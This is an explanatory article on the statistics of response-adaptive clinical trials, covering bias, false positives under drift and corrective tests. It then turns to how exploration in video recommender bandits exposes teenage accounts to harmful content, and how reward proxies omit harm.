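Even the best arm looks worse than it is, and the errors may not cancel when two arms are compared. Nie and colleagues give an example in which two treatments get one patient each and a third patient gets whichever did better. If the success rates are 0.25 and 0.35, the true gap is 0.10, but their formulas give an average observed gap of 0.13 if ties go to the better treatment and 0.05 if ties go to the worse one.

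The bias matters less in larger trials. Robertson and colleagues quote a formula for it, which holds for success-or-failure outcomes without early stopping:

$$\text{bias}(\hat p_k) = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(N_k, \hat p_k)}{\mathbb{E}[N_k]},$$

where $N_k$ is the number of patients on treatment $k$ and $\hat p_k$ their observed success rate. The numerator measures how strongly good results attract patients, and the denominator grows with the trial. In the two-attempt example it gives 0.1875/1.5, or 0.125, which is the shortfall from 0.5 to 0.375. For the play-the-winner urn the bias tends to be small, but it can be larger for rules that skew the allocation heavily. Few researchers check. Song, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs*, reviewed 36 studies and found that bias was relevant to 35 of them, of which only eight measured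 it.

### False positives when treatments are equal

A significance test compares the observed difference with the spread of differences that chance alone would produce. Trialists usually set the threshold so that, if the treatments are equally effective, the test finds a difference 5% of the time, a limit that regulators expect of confirmatory trials. The usual calculation of the spread due to chance can be wrong under adaptive allocation.

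*Inference for Batched Bandits* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2020) traces the problem to trials in which no treatment is best. If one treatment is better, the algorithm eventually assigns more patients to it, and the final split between the groups becomes predictable. If the treatments are equal, the split can end up almost anywhere, so the precision of the comparison varies from trial to trial. Because of this variation, the estimated difference between treatments does not follow the bell curve that standard tests assume, however large each batch of patients is. Nearly equal treatments cause a similar problem because the algorithm cannot tell them apart either.

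Keeping allocation probabilities away from 0 and 1 does not restore the standard tests for every allocation rule, even in large trials. Zhang and colleagues prove that these tests can fail under Thompson sampling with such limits, although Robertson and colleagues suggest that the limits are enough.

Rules that aim for statistical power rather than patient benefit can also fail badly. *A computational method for type I error rate control* (Baas, Pin and colleagues, 2025) cites a 50-patient design with such a rule, which assigns more patients to the treatment whose outcomes vary more. Its type I error rate was as high as 82.2%. A likely cause is that a treatment with three successes in three patients shows no variation, so the rule assigns it few further patients and the usual test treats its 100% success rate as exact.

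### When outcomes drift during the trial

A *time trend* is a change in patients or background care that alters outcomes regardless of treatment. It can make two identical treatments appear different. Suppose the first 100 patients are split evenly between treatments A and B, and 30% recover. The algorithm then assigns 80 of the next 100 patients to A, perhaps after a brief lucky streak. Meanwhile, care improves, and 50% of those 100 patients recover.

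| | On A | Recovered | On B | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | 50 | 15 (30%) | 50 | 15 (30%) |
| Next 100 patients | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| All 200 | 130 | 55 (42%) | 70 | 25 (36%) |

Treatment A looks better overall only because a larger share of its patients arrived late, when patients on both treatments did better. If recovery had fallen from 50% to 30% instead, A would have looked worse, with 38% of its patients recovering against 44% for the other treatment. If patients had had an equal chance of receiving either treatment throughout, both would have shown 40% recovery.

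A gap of six or seven points is not significant in a trial of this size, but it makes a false positive more likely. If the allocation always followed this course, an ordinary 5% test would declare A better in about one trial in seven. The error also affects later allocation. Thompson sampling, using the pooled totals, would assign the next patient to A with a probability of about 0.81.

Such changes occurred in BATTLE-1, a lung cancer trial that recruited from 2006 to 2009. Its later part enrolled more smokers and more patients who had already received the control treatment. *Response adaptive designs for binary responses* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2017) mentions this case and points out that trials for rare diseases, where the case for adaptive allocation is strongest, recruit slowly and so leave more time for outcomes to drift.

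The study simulated 5,000 trials of identical treatments for each combination of allocation rule and time trend. In one set, each trial enrolled 200 patients in ten groups of 20. Patients with a certain biomarker had a 60% chance of success, and the others had a 30% chance. In the version with a trend, the share of patients with the biomarker rose from 50% to 95% during the trial, which raised the overall success rate from 45% to 58.5%. The analysis did not adjust for the biomarker.

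| Allocation rule | Arms | Type I error, no drift | Type I error, drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomization | 2 | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| Damped Thompson sampling | 2 | 7.3% | 12.2% |
| Power-preserving rule | 2 | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| Gittins index rule | 2 | 5.0% | 14.7% |
| Gittins index rule | 3 | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Gittins index rule, control group protected | 3 | 4.1% | 4.8% |

The Gittins index is a score for each arm that includes the value of what would be learned by assigning more patients to it. The version in the table randomly assigns patients based on these scores and gives heavy weight to patient benefit. In the protected version, the probability of assigning a patient to the control group never drops below one third, its equal share.

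Villar and colleagues conclude that a trend has to change the success rate by more than 25% before it causes concern. Their results fit a relative change of 25% better than a change of 25 percentage points, since they report substantial inflation once a success rate of 30% rises by eight points. On that reading the threshold is not reassuring, because a change of that size is quite plausible over a three-year trial.

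### Loss of power

An uneven split also makes a real difference between treatments harder to detect, because the precision of a comparison depends mostly on the smaller group. If outcomes vary equally on both treatments, the variance of the estimated difference is proportional to $1/n_A + 1/n_B$, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the group sizes. A trial of 200 patients split 180 to 20 is therefore only as precise as a trial of 72 patients split evenly.

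Song and colleagues give an extreme example from a simulated trial of 116 patients. A Gittins index rule gave 88% of them the better treatment, but the trial's power was 23.7%, compared with 90% under equal randomization.

Some allocation rules avoid this loss of power. For a simple difference in success rates, the most powerful split assigns patients to each treatment roughly in proportion to the standard deviation of its outcomes, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is its success rate. This rule, called *Neyman allocation*, has an ethical flaw when both treatments work well: more patients get the worse treatment, because its outcomes vary more. With success rates of 0.7 and 0.9, 60% of patients get the worse one.

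The power-preserving rule in the table avoids this by minimizing the expected number of failures for a given precision. It gives treatment 1 a share of

$$\frac{\sqrt{p_1}}{\sqrt{p_0}+\sqrt{p_1}},$$

using estimates of the two success rates, so the better treatment always gets more patients. In simulations that Robertson and colleagues describe, one way of applying this rule had at least as much power as equal randomization in every case, with fewer failures. The benefit is small, though. For success rates of 0.25 and 0.35, the better treatment gets 54% of patients, which means less than one extra success in 200. The rule keeps its power largely by adapting very little.

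Trials with several arms make it easier to combine high power with giving more patients the best treatment. Villar and colleagues simulated a three-arm trial in which one experimental treatment had a success rate of 57.5% and the other two arms had 30%. Equal randomization had 82% power and gave a third of patients the best treatment. The Gittins rule with a protected control group had 88% power and gave 55% of patients the best treatment. Both figures rose because the rule took patients mainly from the ineffective experimental arm, while power depended on comparing the best arm with the control. Without the protected control group, 76% of patients got the best treatment, but power fell to 66%.

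Song and colleagues also report a two-arm simulation in which an adaptive design had 85.0% power, compared with 74.2% for equal randomization, and gave 58.4% of patients the better treatment. The adaptive design used patients' characteristics to allocate treatment and to analyse the results, whereas the equally randomized design used a plain t-test. Part of the gain in power may therefore come from the better analysis, which an equally randomized trial could also use.

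### Re-randomization and exact tests

A *re-randomization test* estimates how often the allocation procedure alone would produce a difference as large as the observed one. Statisticians keep every patient's outcome fixed, as though treatment had made no difference, and rerun the allocation algorithm thousands of times. Each run reassigns the same patients and yields a new difference between the groups. If fewer than 5% of runs match or exceed the observed difference, the result is statistically significant.

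The Michigan ECMO trial is small enough to work by hand. The second baby died and all the others survived. The only assignment that separates the outcomes completely in ECMO's favour puts that baby alone on conventional treatment. The urn produces this sequence with probability

$$\frac12\cdot\frac13\cdot\frac34\cdot\frac45\cdots\frac{10}{11} = \frac{1}{22} \approx 0.045.$$

So even if ECMO had made no difference, the urn would have produced this result in one trial out of 22. Counting the opposite result, in which conventional treatment looks perfect, doubles the probability to 9%. The trial's result is suggestive evidence, but it falls well short of the proof that the investigators announced.

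This test works under any time trend because the trend is already in the fixed outcomes, so every rerun contains it. It requires a randomized rule that statisticians can reproduce exactly, so it doesn't work with deterministic rules, and staff who override assignments undermine it. Its main drawback is lower power. When Villar and colleagues applied it to the Gittins rule, the type I error rate stayed between 4.4% and 4.8% even under the strongest trend they tested. But in a 150-patient trial with success rates of 30% and 70% and no trend, the test had 61% power, compared with 81% for an adjusted standard test and 99% for equal randomization. However, the adaptive rule gave 87% of patients the better treatment and produced 22 more successes than equal randomization.

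An *exact test* instead calculates the probability of every possible final result under the allocation rule, then sets the threshold so that the type I error rate stays below 5% at every success rate the two treatments might share. Baas and colleagues use an algorithm that can do this for up to 1,000 patients, up from about 100. They also designed allocation rules that maximize average power subject to limits on type I error. The best combination had substantially more power than equal allocation and gave more patients the better treatment.

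These guarantees hold for two arms with success-or-failure outcomes, under a model in which success rates stay constant and each outcome arrives before the next assignment. The new rules also had less power than other adaptive rules under the re-randomization test, so they may lose much of their advantage in a trial where investigators expect drift.

### Analysis by stage

In the drift example, the treatments are level within each stage, and the false difference appears only on pooling. Zhang and colleagues built their method on this fact. They compare the treatments within each batch of patients, during which the odds do not change, divide each difference by its own standard error, and combine the results with equal weights:

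$$Z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\hat\Delta_t}{\sigma\sqrt{1/n_{A,t}+1/n_{B,t}}}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of batches, $\hat\Delta_t$ the observed difference in batch $t$, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of individual outcomes, and $n_{A,t}$ and $n_{B,t}$ the group sizes. In large batches each term follows the standard bell curve whatever the allocation was, so their combination does too. In the drift example both terms are 0, and so is $Z$. The weights are fixed beforehand because weights that depended on the later splits would let the adaptive allocation distort the result again.

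The method assumes that each batch includes a reasonable number of patients on each treatment. It also assumes that the difference between treatments stays constant, even if the overall success rate changes. If the difference changes, the analyst can only estimate it separately for each batch.

Weighting batches equally wastes information when the split between arms becomes extreme. Suppose a first batch of 100 patients is split evenly and a second is split 98 to 2. The second batch adds as much noise to $Z$ as the first but little signal, so the combined test has less power than a test on the first batch alone. In more moderate simulations, with batches of 25 and allocation probabilities held between 0.1 and 0.9, Zhang and colleagues found only a slight loss of power compared with the best alternative. Their method controlled type I error more reliably in trials of up to about 300 patients,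 and still controlled it when outcomes drifted.

### Reweighting by the recorded probabilities

Another correction, *inverse probability weighting*, divides each patient's outcome by the probability, recorded at assignment, of getting the treatment they received. Patients whose assignment was unlikely therefore count more. In the drift example, the 15 recoveries on A in the first half count as 15/0.5, or 30, and the 40 in the second half count as 40/0.8, or 50. The total is 80 out of 200, or 40%. The same calculation for B also gives 40%, so the false difference disappears.

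Weighting can make the estimate unstable. Suppose the arm with a true success rate of 0.5 is tried again with probability 0.9 after a success and 0.1 after a failure. Across many runs, the plain average comes to 0.40, while the weighted average is exactly 0.5. But in the rare run where a failure is followed by a success, the success counts as ten, and the estimated success rate is 500%. In the original version, where the algorithm never returns to the arm after a failure, weighting can't correct the bias because there are no later outcomes to weight.

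Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, address this in two steps. They apply the weights only to the gap between each outcome and a prediction from earlier data, which reduces the variance without adding bias. Then they give less influence to periods when the probability of assigning the treatment was low, in their simplest scheme in proportion to the square root of that probability. The resulting estimate approximately follows a bell curve in large samples, even if the allocation never settles.

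The proof requires recorded probabilities that never reach zero and do not shrink too fast, so the algorithm must keep trying bad arms more often than the theoretical minimum. In the simulations, the imposed floor guaranteed each arm only about 35 of 100,000 observations, and the 95% confidence intervals still contained the true value roughly 95% of the time. When one arm was clearly best, though, the plain average often had the smaller error.

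The proof also requires a stable population, which is an important limitation in a long trial. In the drift example, the square-root scheme gives expected estimates of 41% for A and 38% for B. About half the false difference returns because the scheme gives less weight to the second period for B than for A. Plain weighting does not have this problem. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) develops guarantees for plain weighting, with and without predictions, that treat random assignment as the only source of chance. These guarantees apply to the average result among the trial's own participants, and extending that result to later patients requires a further argument.

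### Modelling the trend

Analysts can also include the trend in a statistical model. Villar and colleagues found that this brought type I error back to about 5% when the model described the trend correctly and they corrected for arms with too few patients. But nobody knows the shape of a trend in advance, and the relevant patient characteristic may not have been recorded. Even with the biomarker measured, the unprotected Gittins rule had 37% power in a three-arm trial, compared with 70% for equal randomization.

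Bayesian analysis also needs a model that includes the trend. If the model omits the trend, the analysis falsely favors A, just as the pooled percentages do. Advocates of Bayesian analysis are right that the calculation needs no adjustment for the changing allocation odds when the model of outcomes is correct.

No single method for preventing false conclusions under adaptive allocation has become standard. Of the 36 studies that Song and colleagues reviewed, 23 adjusted the final analysis and 12 relied mainly on properties of the allocation design. The evidence for these methods came mostly from theory and simulation, and only five studies described a real trial or a deployed system. One of the five used conventional methods to analyse its long-term outcomes and reported no correction for the adaptive allocation.

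## How exploration shows users unsuitable content

In a clinical trial, doctors have examined every treatment before the algorithm can assign it. Video platforms cannot examine every video this way, because people post about 34 million a day on TikTok alone, according to *Self-harm, eating disorders, golly dolls and Bernard Manning*, Hand's investigation for the British radio station LBC. A new video has no viewing record, so the recommender has to show it to some users to collect data on whether people like it.

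Suppose each new video gets 100 trial showings, and one in 1,000 is unsuitable for children but has passed the platform's checks. Trial showings alone would then show unsuitable videos 3.4 million times a day. They would not reliably filter out those videos, because clicks and watch time do not measure harm.

The recommender may have plenty of data on the videos but has almost none on a new user. It therefore shows the user a varied mix and adjusts it according to what holds their attention.

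### Testing a video and testing a user

In a Google study of the long-term value of exploration, Su and colleagues (2023) separate *item exploration*, which estimates how good a video is, from *user exploration*, which looks for interests a user has not yet shown. The results of item exploration affect everyone who might see the video later, while the results of user exploration mainly affect that user.

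Item exploration is risky because hardly anyone has seen the video yet, whereas user exploration can do harm even with a video that millions have seen. A popular video about fasting may be harmless to most adults, but the algorithm may show it to a girl recovering from anorexia. Checking videos more thoroughly would do little to prevent this, because the danger depends on who is watching.

Exploration is therefore riskiest on a new account. Platforms mostly rely on the age users declare, so a 12-year-old who enters an adult's date of birth gets the adult candidate pool. Nothing on a new account indicates whether its owner is depressed or has an eating disorder.

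Early responses also change the system's estimates more than later ones. Suppose the system estimates a user's interest in dieting videos in the same way that Thompson sampling estimates a treatment's success rate, starting from a uniform prior. If a new user watches the first such video to the end, the estimated chance that they will finish another rises from 50% to 67%. For a user who has finished 10 of the last 100, finishing the next one raises the estimate only from 10.8% to 11.7%. A teenager may finish a video because it is disturbing, and the system would still count this as interest.

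It is less clear that algorithms explore more on new accounts. Su and colleagues used a *neural linear bandit*, which adds a measure of uncertainty to a neural network's predictions. This uncertainty was higher for new items but almost unrelated to how active the user was, with a correlation of about 0.02. An algorithm that explores wherever this measure is high would therefore explore about as much for new users as for regular ones. On that platform, at least, the extra danger to new users would come from the system's lack of information about them and the weight it gives their first few responses.

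### What platforms have measured

Exploration makes recommendations worse in the short term because the system shows something other than its top-ranked item. Researchers at the large platforms have studied whether users eventually benefit.

*Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports early live tests of two ways to explore users' interests, run on a Google platform with billions of users. The first method pushed the recommender towards random choice. In offline tests at a moderate setting, the share of pairs of recommended items that came from different topics rose from 78% to 86%, while a standard accuracy score fell from 0.070 to 0.053. In the live tests, the method did not significantly improve users' enjoyment of the platform, and the results at the moderate setting were slightly worse.

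The other method quadrupled the reward whenever a user responded well to a topic they had not interacted with in the past seven days. It produced about the same variety, but accuracy fell less, to 0.063. In a six-week live test, users' overall enjoyment rose significantly. A refined version also increased the number of casual users (active on one to four days in a two-week period) who became regular users. Users therefore benefited from finding new interests rather than from variety itself.

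However, the bonus went to any new topic that a user responded to. If a 14-year-old started watching videos about extreme dieting, a system of this kind would count that as a new interest and receive four times the usual reward. Chen and colleagues measured enjoyment and return visits but did not measure harm.

A later experiment on Facebook Watch, Meta's video service, shows more clearly who loses from exploration and who benefits. *PIE* (Mahajan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that looks for creators a user has never engaged with but might like, judging by what similar users watch. It removes creators whose videos are clickbait or have done badly in earlier exploration, then uses Thompson sampling to choose among the rest. About 6% of the videos users saw were exploratory.

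For four weeks, Mahajan and colleagues separately varied whether users saw exploratory videos and whether the model that ranked their other videos had learned from exploration data. The table compares three groups with users who had neither. A "strong connection" is repeated engagement with one creator within a set period.

| Group | Engagement | Strong connections |
|---|---|---|
| Saw exploratory videos | −0.53% | +0.55% |
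| Had a model trained on exploration data | +0.28% | No significant change |
| Both | No significant change | +3.50% |

Users who saw exploratory videos without the better model engaged less. If the whole drop came from the 6% of videos that were exploratory, each of these drew about 9% less engagement than the video it replaced. Users who saw no exploratory videos still benefited from what the system had learned from other users. For users who had both the exploratory videos and the better model, the loss and gain in engagement roughly cancelled out, and they formed more lasting attachments to creators.

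Ordinary experiments can miss part of the benefit of exploration. If exploration helps a good video find an audience, the recommender will start showing it to the comparison group too, and the difference between the groups shrinks. Su and colleagues avoided this by dividing the videos as well as the users, so each group saw only its own share of the videos. Exploration increased the number of videos that went on to find an audience. In a separate test, they reduced the pool of videos available to some users, and those users had a worse experience over time.

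More recent experiments had similar results, with small gains. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024) reports that enjoyment rose by 0.09% and daily users by 0.05% in a live test of a recommender that mixed familiar content with content for users in the mood to explore. In another live test, described in *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2024), a language model suggested new topics for each user, and more users engaged with a wide range of interests than under the contextual bandit the platform had been using.

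### When novelty stops helping

Averages over all users can hide those for whom exploration has become a nuisance. In *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026) define a user's saturation point as the level of exploration beyond which more brings no further benefit. They looked for this point in two public datasets, one with a million film ratings from 6,040 people and the other with 19 million plays by 1,000 music listeners.

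Four standard algorithms generated recommendations for each user, and the study measured how widely each list ranged across topics. The main measure of benefit was whether the list contained the item the user chose next. For music, one algorithm did steadily worse as its lists became more varied, while the others levelled off, fluctuated or stayed near zero. For films, performance mostly stayed flat as variety increased. The benefit of variety levelled off sooner for users with short histories, which suggests that a fixed amount of exploration suits newcomers least.

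The evidence is weaker than the word "saturation" implies, because nobody in the study saw these recommendations. A list that covers many topics has less room for the topic the user was about to choose, so its score can fall even if the user would have welcomed the variety. Short histories also make any algorithm's predictions worse. To show that people tire of novelty, researchers would have to vary how much of it real users see, as Mahajan and colleagues did, and compare new users with long-standing ones.

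### What new teenage accounts are shown

Researchers outside the platforms cannot run such experiments, so they create accounts that pose as teenagers and record what appears. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (Eltaher, Gajula and colleagues, 2026), one of the most systematic recent audits, used 20 accounts on YouTube, Instagram and TikTok, half with a declared age of 13 and half of 18. Some accounts only scrolled, watching 300 videos for about 20 seconds each without liking, following or searching, and skipping videos that were not in English. The table gives the results for these accounts, with each figure based on two accounts.

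| Platform | Harmful videos, age 13 | Harmful videos, age 18 | Time to first, age 13 | Time to first, age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 15.0% | 8.2% | 3 min 6 s | 3 min 31 s |
| Instagram | 14.2% | 8.2% | 4 min 2 s | 4 min 12 s |
| TikTok | 7.8% | 5.7% | 3 min 49 s | 8 min 10 s |

The accounts with the younger age saw more harmful videos on every platform, although the platforms promise children stricter treatment. The times to the first harmful video add little to the percentages, because if 8% of a feed is harmful and each video takes 20 seconds, the first harmful one will appear after about four minutes on average.

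The label "harmful" also covers a wide range of videos. Most of those counted as harmful were of low severity, a category that included stand-up comedy about politics and parodies of controversial podcasters. The two scrolling YouTube accounts with a declared age of 13 saw no videos rated highly severe. On TikTok, at most four of 600 videos were rated highly severe.

Each figure comes from just two accounts, and the audit's data show how much feeds can vary. Another pair of YouTube accounts with a user age of 13 scrolled passively through 100 videos before searching for anything, and 7% of those videos were harmful, compared with 15% for the pair that scrolled throughout. Either the feeds got worse over time, or two accounts with the same settings can get very different videos. The gap between ages 13 and 18 is therefore suggestive at best. The YouTube figures also reflect little supervision,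 because the researchers chose the least restrictive parental settings.

The LBC investigation was smaller and less systematic, but it separated what a new account saw before and after a search. Hand's team created two TikTok accounts for fictional 13-year-olds. On the boy's account, the team only viewed what the algorithm suggested, and the feed included graphic explanations of sex acts. The girl's feed contained racist material before any search. After one search for "skinny", videos glorifying anorexia filled her feed within minutes.

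TikTok replied that teen accounts have more than 50 preset safety features and settings, and that of the content it removes for breaking its rules, it takes down 99% before anyone reports it. The 99% figure does not answer the investigation because it covers only content TikTok removed. It could be true even if TikTok had missed most of the harmful content.

Restricting an account does not always block unsuitable content. For *TikTok’s parental controls fail to protect children*, People vs Big Tech registered four accounts as 13-year-olds in May 2026 and switched on Restricted Mode, which TikTok offers parents as a way to limit inappropriate content. The first search on two of the accounts, for "#skinny", returned videos promoting anorexia. TikTok did not respond to the group's request for comment. The accounts spent nearly all their time on search results, so the test shows gaps in the filter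 but does not measure the effects of exploration.

Real teenagers may see less of this content than test accounts do. The August study *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) treats its results as an upper bound on what the algorithm can serve, because test accounts follow simple scripts and have no friends or browsing habits. Surveys ask real teenagers but rely on their memory. In April and May 2026, researchers surveyed 1,825 British teenagers aged 13 to 17 for the Molly Rose Foundation (2026), a charity. Over a third said they were still seeing high-risk content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders, a similar share to the previous summer.

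The research firm Revealing Reality, which meets hundreds of children every year, has found much less explicitly harmful material in most children's feeds than when TikTok first became popular. Both findings can be true because teenagers watch so many videos. A child who watches 300 a day sees 2,100 a week. If one video in 5,000 were high-risk, and all children watching that many were equally likely to come across one, about a third of them would see at least one in a week.

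### Whether exploration is to blame

An audit records which videos appeared but not why the system chose them. The system might show a new account a harmful video to test it, because the video is popular with everyone, or because of something the system has already inferred about the user. Even accounts that never search or click give the system some information, because they watch some videos for 20 seconds and skip others.

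Judging by the timing, the racist videos shown to the girl's account before her search probably came more from exploration or popularity, and the anorexia videos shown after it came more from a learned preference. But searching did not always make things worse. In the audit by Eltaher and colleagues, 10% of the videos that TikTok showed to the younger accounts were harmful after searches for words such as "football", compared with 4.5% after searches for words such as "fasting" and "depressed".

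If YouTube explored at the rate Facebook Watch did in its experiment, exploratory videos would make up only 6% of the feed. Even if all of them were harmful, they could not account for the 15% that the younger accounts saw. This comparison is rough because YouTube's rate may be higher, especially for new users.

The platforms could settle the question from their own records. Facebook Watch's system inserts exploratory videos in a separate step, so Meta could compare how often those videos and the rest of the feed turn out to be harmful. It would have to compare videos shown to similar users, because exploration may show a vulnerable teenager a harmful video that then leads to many more, which the system counts as exploitation.

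### The harm from exploring too little

Reducing exploration would not necessarily make teenagers safer. A recommender that stops exploring keeps relying on its early estimates of what users like, and for some users those estimates lead to unsuitable content.

In 2025 the Molly Rose Foundation tested accounts posing as a 15-year-old girl who had already engaged with content about suicide and self-harm, according to *TikTok and Instagram accused of pushing suicide-related content to teens* (Galvin, 2025). Of the videos recommended to these accounts, 97% of 300 on Instagram and 96% of 242 on TikTok were harmful, according to *Tik Tok and Instagram accused of targeting children with self-harm and suicide* (2025), from the British charity CARE. Amnesty International found a similar but milder pattern with 40 TikTok accounts posing as 13-year-olds. After five to six hours, nearly half the videos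 shown to the accounts that had expressed an interest in mental health were potentially harmful, according to the preprint of an audit by Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues (2025).

These percentages are far higher than the 8% to 15% that the passive accounts saw. The studies defined harm differently, so the exact ratio means little, but the gap suggests that exploitation causes most of the harm once a user has responded to harmful content. A feed that is 97% harmful contains almost no exploration, or at least none that leads away from the subject. More exploration, using suitable videos about other subjects, would have improved this feed.

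New creators also lose out if the system never tries their work. The findings of Su and colleagues directly support this, and exploration on Facebook Watch spread viewing more evenly across topics and increased new strong connections with creators by 0.85%. Being too cautious has a similar effect. In simulations from *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025), a method that guaranteed no large drop in reward barely recommended new items.

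The benefits of exploration don't justify testing unchecked videos on children. Those benefits come from finding new interests and new creators, and a recommender can look for both among videos that people have already judged suitable. The argument for exploration is strongest for user exploration among well-known videos, and weakest for using a 13-year-old's feed to find out whether a new upload is any good.

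### Who pays, and who agreed to it

On an established platform, nearly all users are exposed to the downsides of exploration and also benefit from it. Results from Facebook Watch suggest that the tradeoff is worthwhile on average, at least as measured by engagement. But average engagement leaves out the most serious harm. A video about methods of self-harm may have no effect on 999 viewers but do lasting damage to the thousandth, and slightly better recommendations don't make up for that damage.

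Unlike most trial patients, users never gave informed consent to exploration. A 13-year-old is especially unlikely to realise that some items in the feed are there to collect data.

Labelling exploratory items would be a modest improvement. *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2021) starts from the problem that these items often do not match a user's interests, and studies what happens when the system tells users it is exploring. A label would tell users that a strange recommendation may not reflect anything the system has inferred about them, but it would not help someone who has already seen the video.

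The recommender in *Exploration on Demand* (2025) gives users more control by letting them turn exploration on and off. With exploration on, recommendations were more varied and surprising, but standard methods produced considerably more relevant ones.

Every user has a reason to opt out and let others do the exploring. According to the Facebook Watch figures, a user who opts out avoids the 0.53% loss of engagement and keeps the 0.28% gain from other people's data. If most users opted out, there would be little data to produce that gain, and new creators would struggle to find an audience.

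The same figures show that a platform can exempt some people without depriving them of the benefits. Children are the obvious candidates, at least for trials of new videos. Adults' responses would be a poorer guide to what children enjoy, so recommendations for children might improve more slowly. The exemption would also miss any child who registered as an adult.

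## What happens when the reward leaves out the harm

A bandit algorithm can work exactly as designed and still do harm, because it increases only the reward, and the reward leaves out most of what can go wrong. Suppose a platform can show people one of two videos. Of every 1,000 people who see video A, 120 click and 12 later feel distressed. Of every 1,000 who see video B, 100 click and 2 later feel distressed. An algorithm that is rewarded for clicks will settle on A, and it does more harm the better it works. By Lai and Robbins's bound, a good algorithm serving a million people shows B to only about 7,000 of them. This causes about 11,900 cases of distress, compared with 7,000 if the audience were split evenly and 2,000 if everyone saw B.

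An obvious repair is to subtract a penalty $\lambda$, measured in clicks, for each case of distress. The reward per 1,000 showings is then $120 - 12\lambda$ for A and $100 - 2\lambda$ for B, and the two are equal at

$$\lambda^* = \frac{120-100}{12-2} = 2.$$

Above that value, the algorithm switches to B. The platform therefore only needs to decide whether one case of distress matters more than two clicks, without giving distress an exact weight.

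But the penalty applies only to distress that the platform records. If only one in four affected users reports it, the recorded cases fall to 3 and 0.5, and the penalty must exceed 8 to reverse the choice. A penalty of 5, set on the assumption that the reports were complete, would leave A in first place.

Clicks are also only a proxy for what users value, and even a direct rating of enjoyment may be an imperfect one. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers to read 50 comics each and rate every one from 1 to 9. Different groups received recommendations from different algorithms, with the rating as the reward. Afterwards, participants said whether the recommendations had captured their preferences well. The algorithm with the highest average total, 324 points, satisfied 30 of its 39 readers, while epsilon-greedy averaged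 308 points and satisfied 33 of 41. Those shares are too close to rank the two algorithms, but the extra reward came with no visible gain in satisfaction.

### Preferences that change with what people see

In a standard bandit model, each arm's average reward stays fixed. For a recommender, this means assuming that a person's enjoyment of something does not depend on what they have already seen. Liu and colleagues tested this assumption with two further groups, who read the same 50 comics from five series. One group, of 40 people, cycled through the series, while the other, of 38, read ten comics from one series before moving to the next. If preferences were fixed, both groups should give each series about the same average rating.

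The table shows how much higher the ratings were in the group that cycled. "Daily" and "occasional" describe how often participants normally read comics.

| Series | All readers | Daily readers | Occasional readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political (liberal) | +0.57 | −0.66 | +1.48 |
| Political (conservative) | +0.45 | −0.69 | +1.27 |
| Family | +0.29 | −0.39 | +0.78 |
| Gag | +0.13 | −0.56 | +0.64 |
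| Office | +0.05 | −0.65 | +0.55 |

Among all readers combined, the differences were statistically significant for the two political series and the family series. Liu and colleagues conclude that preferences can shift within half an hour and that any bandit algorithm for recommendations should account for such shifts.

The conclusion is plausible, but the effect sizes are uncertain. This comparison included only 33 daily readers, 17 in one group and 16 in the other. The results for all five series went in the same direction, but that could also happen if one group contained more generous raters. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow as well, because the calculation resampled individual ratings as if they were independent, and one person's ratings tend to be similar. Half an hour of reading comics is also too short to show a lasting change in taste, though it can reveal boredom.

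A lasting change in a user's interests would matter more. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of clicking on a cooking video and the same chance of clicking on one about extreme dieting. If repeated exposure raises the chance for dieting videos to 20%, an algorithm that shows them doubles its reward. Its records would not show whether it had discovered the interest or created it.

### Harm to a minority

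The office comics show that an average can hide opposite effects. The order of reading seemed to make almost no difference overall, but when they cycled, daily readers gave lower ratings and occasional readers gave higher ones.

An average can hide serious harm in the same way. In the example of the two videos, all the distress might fall on a vulnerable 2% of viewers, with A distressing 12 of every 20 such people and B distressing 2. With a penalty of one click per case, an algorithm that treats everyone alike still shows everyone A, because the penalty is below the 2 clicks needed to favor B. For the vulnerable group alone, B becomes the better choice once the penalty exceeds 0.04. A contextual bandit that could recognize these people would show them B and everyone else A. Per 1,000 viewers, this would prevent ten of the twelve cases and lose less than one click.

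In this example, knowing who is vulnerable helps far more than raising the penalty. But it is hard to tell from a new account whether the user is vulnerable, and collecting information about users' mental health has its own risks.

### Harm that appears late

Distress may take weeks to appear, and by then the algorithm may have shown the video to thousands more people. Apps that treat addiction face the same difficulty. The review *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (2026) lists sparse and delayed rewards among their design problems.

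Harm can also return after the system has reacted to it. Many safety methods raise a penalty when harm occurs and let it fade when the harm stops. Suppose reports of distress raise the penalty on video A to 6, and the penalty halves every week without new reports. The algorithm switches to video B, so few new reports about A come in. After two weeks without any, the penalty is 1.5, which is below the reversal point of 2, and the algorithm switches back to A.

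In *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization*, Hiremath (2026) calls this *replay* and proposes a test for it. The test exposes a simulated network to harmful content, waits, restores the original visible conditions and introduces the same content again. The algorithm's settings stay frozen and its memory is wiped. Hiremath proves that if the platform still responds to each action as it did before, the content will spread just as far on average the second time.

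The theorem is close to true by definition, since the test removes every place where a memory of the harm could affect the outcome. It is still useful because it shows that a remedy requires either the algorithm to keep choosing differently or the platform to change how the content spreads.

Hiremath's own method keeps a permanent record of harm in the part of the network where it occurred, and the platform then makes content less likely to reach that part. In simulations with 250 nodes, peak reach on the second exposure was 33% of peak reach on the first, compared with 98% when the algorithm could see the record but the platform spread content as before. The system kept 82% of its normal reward under Hiremath's method.

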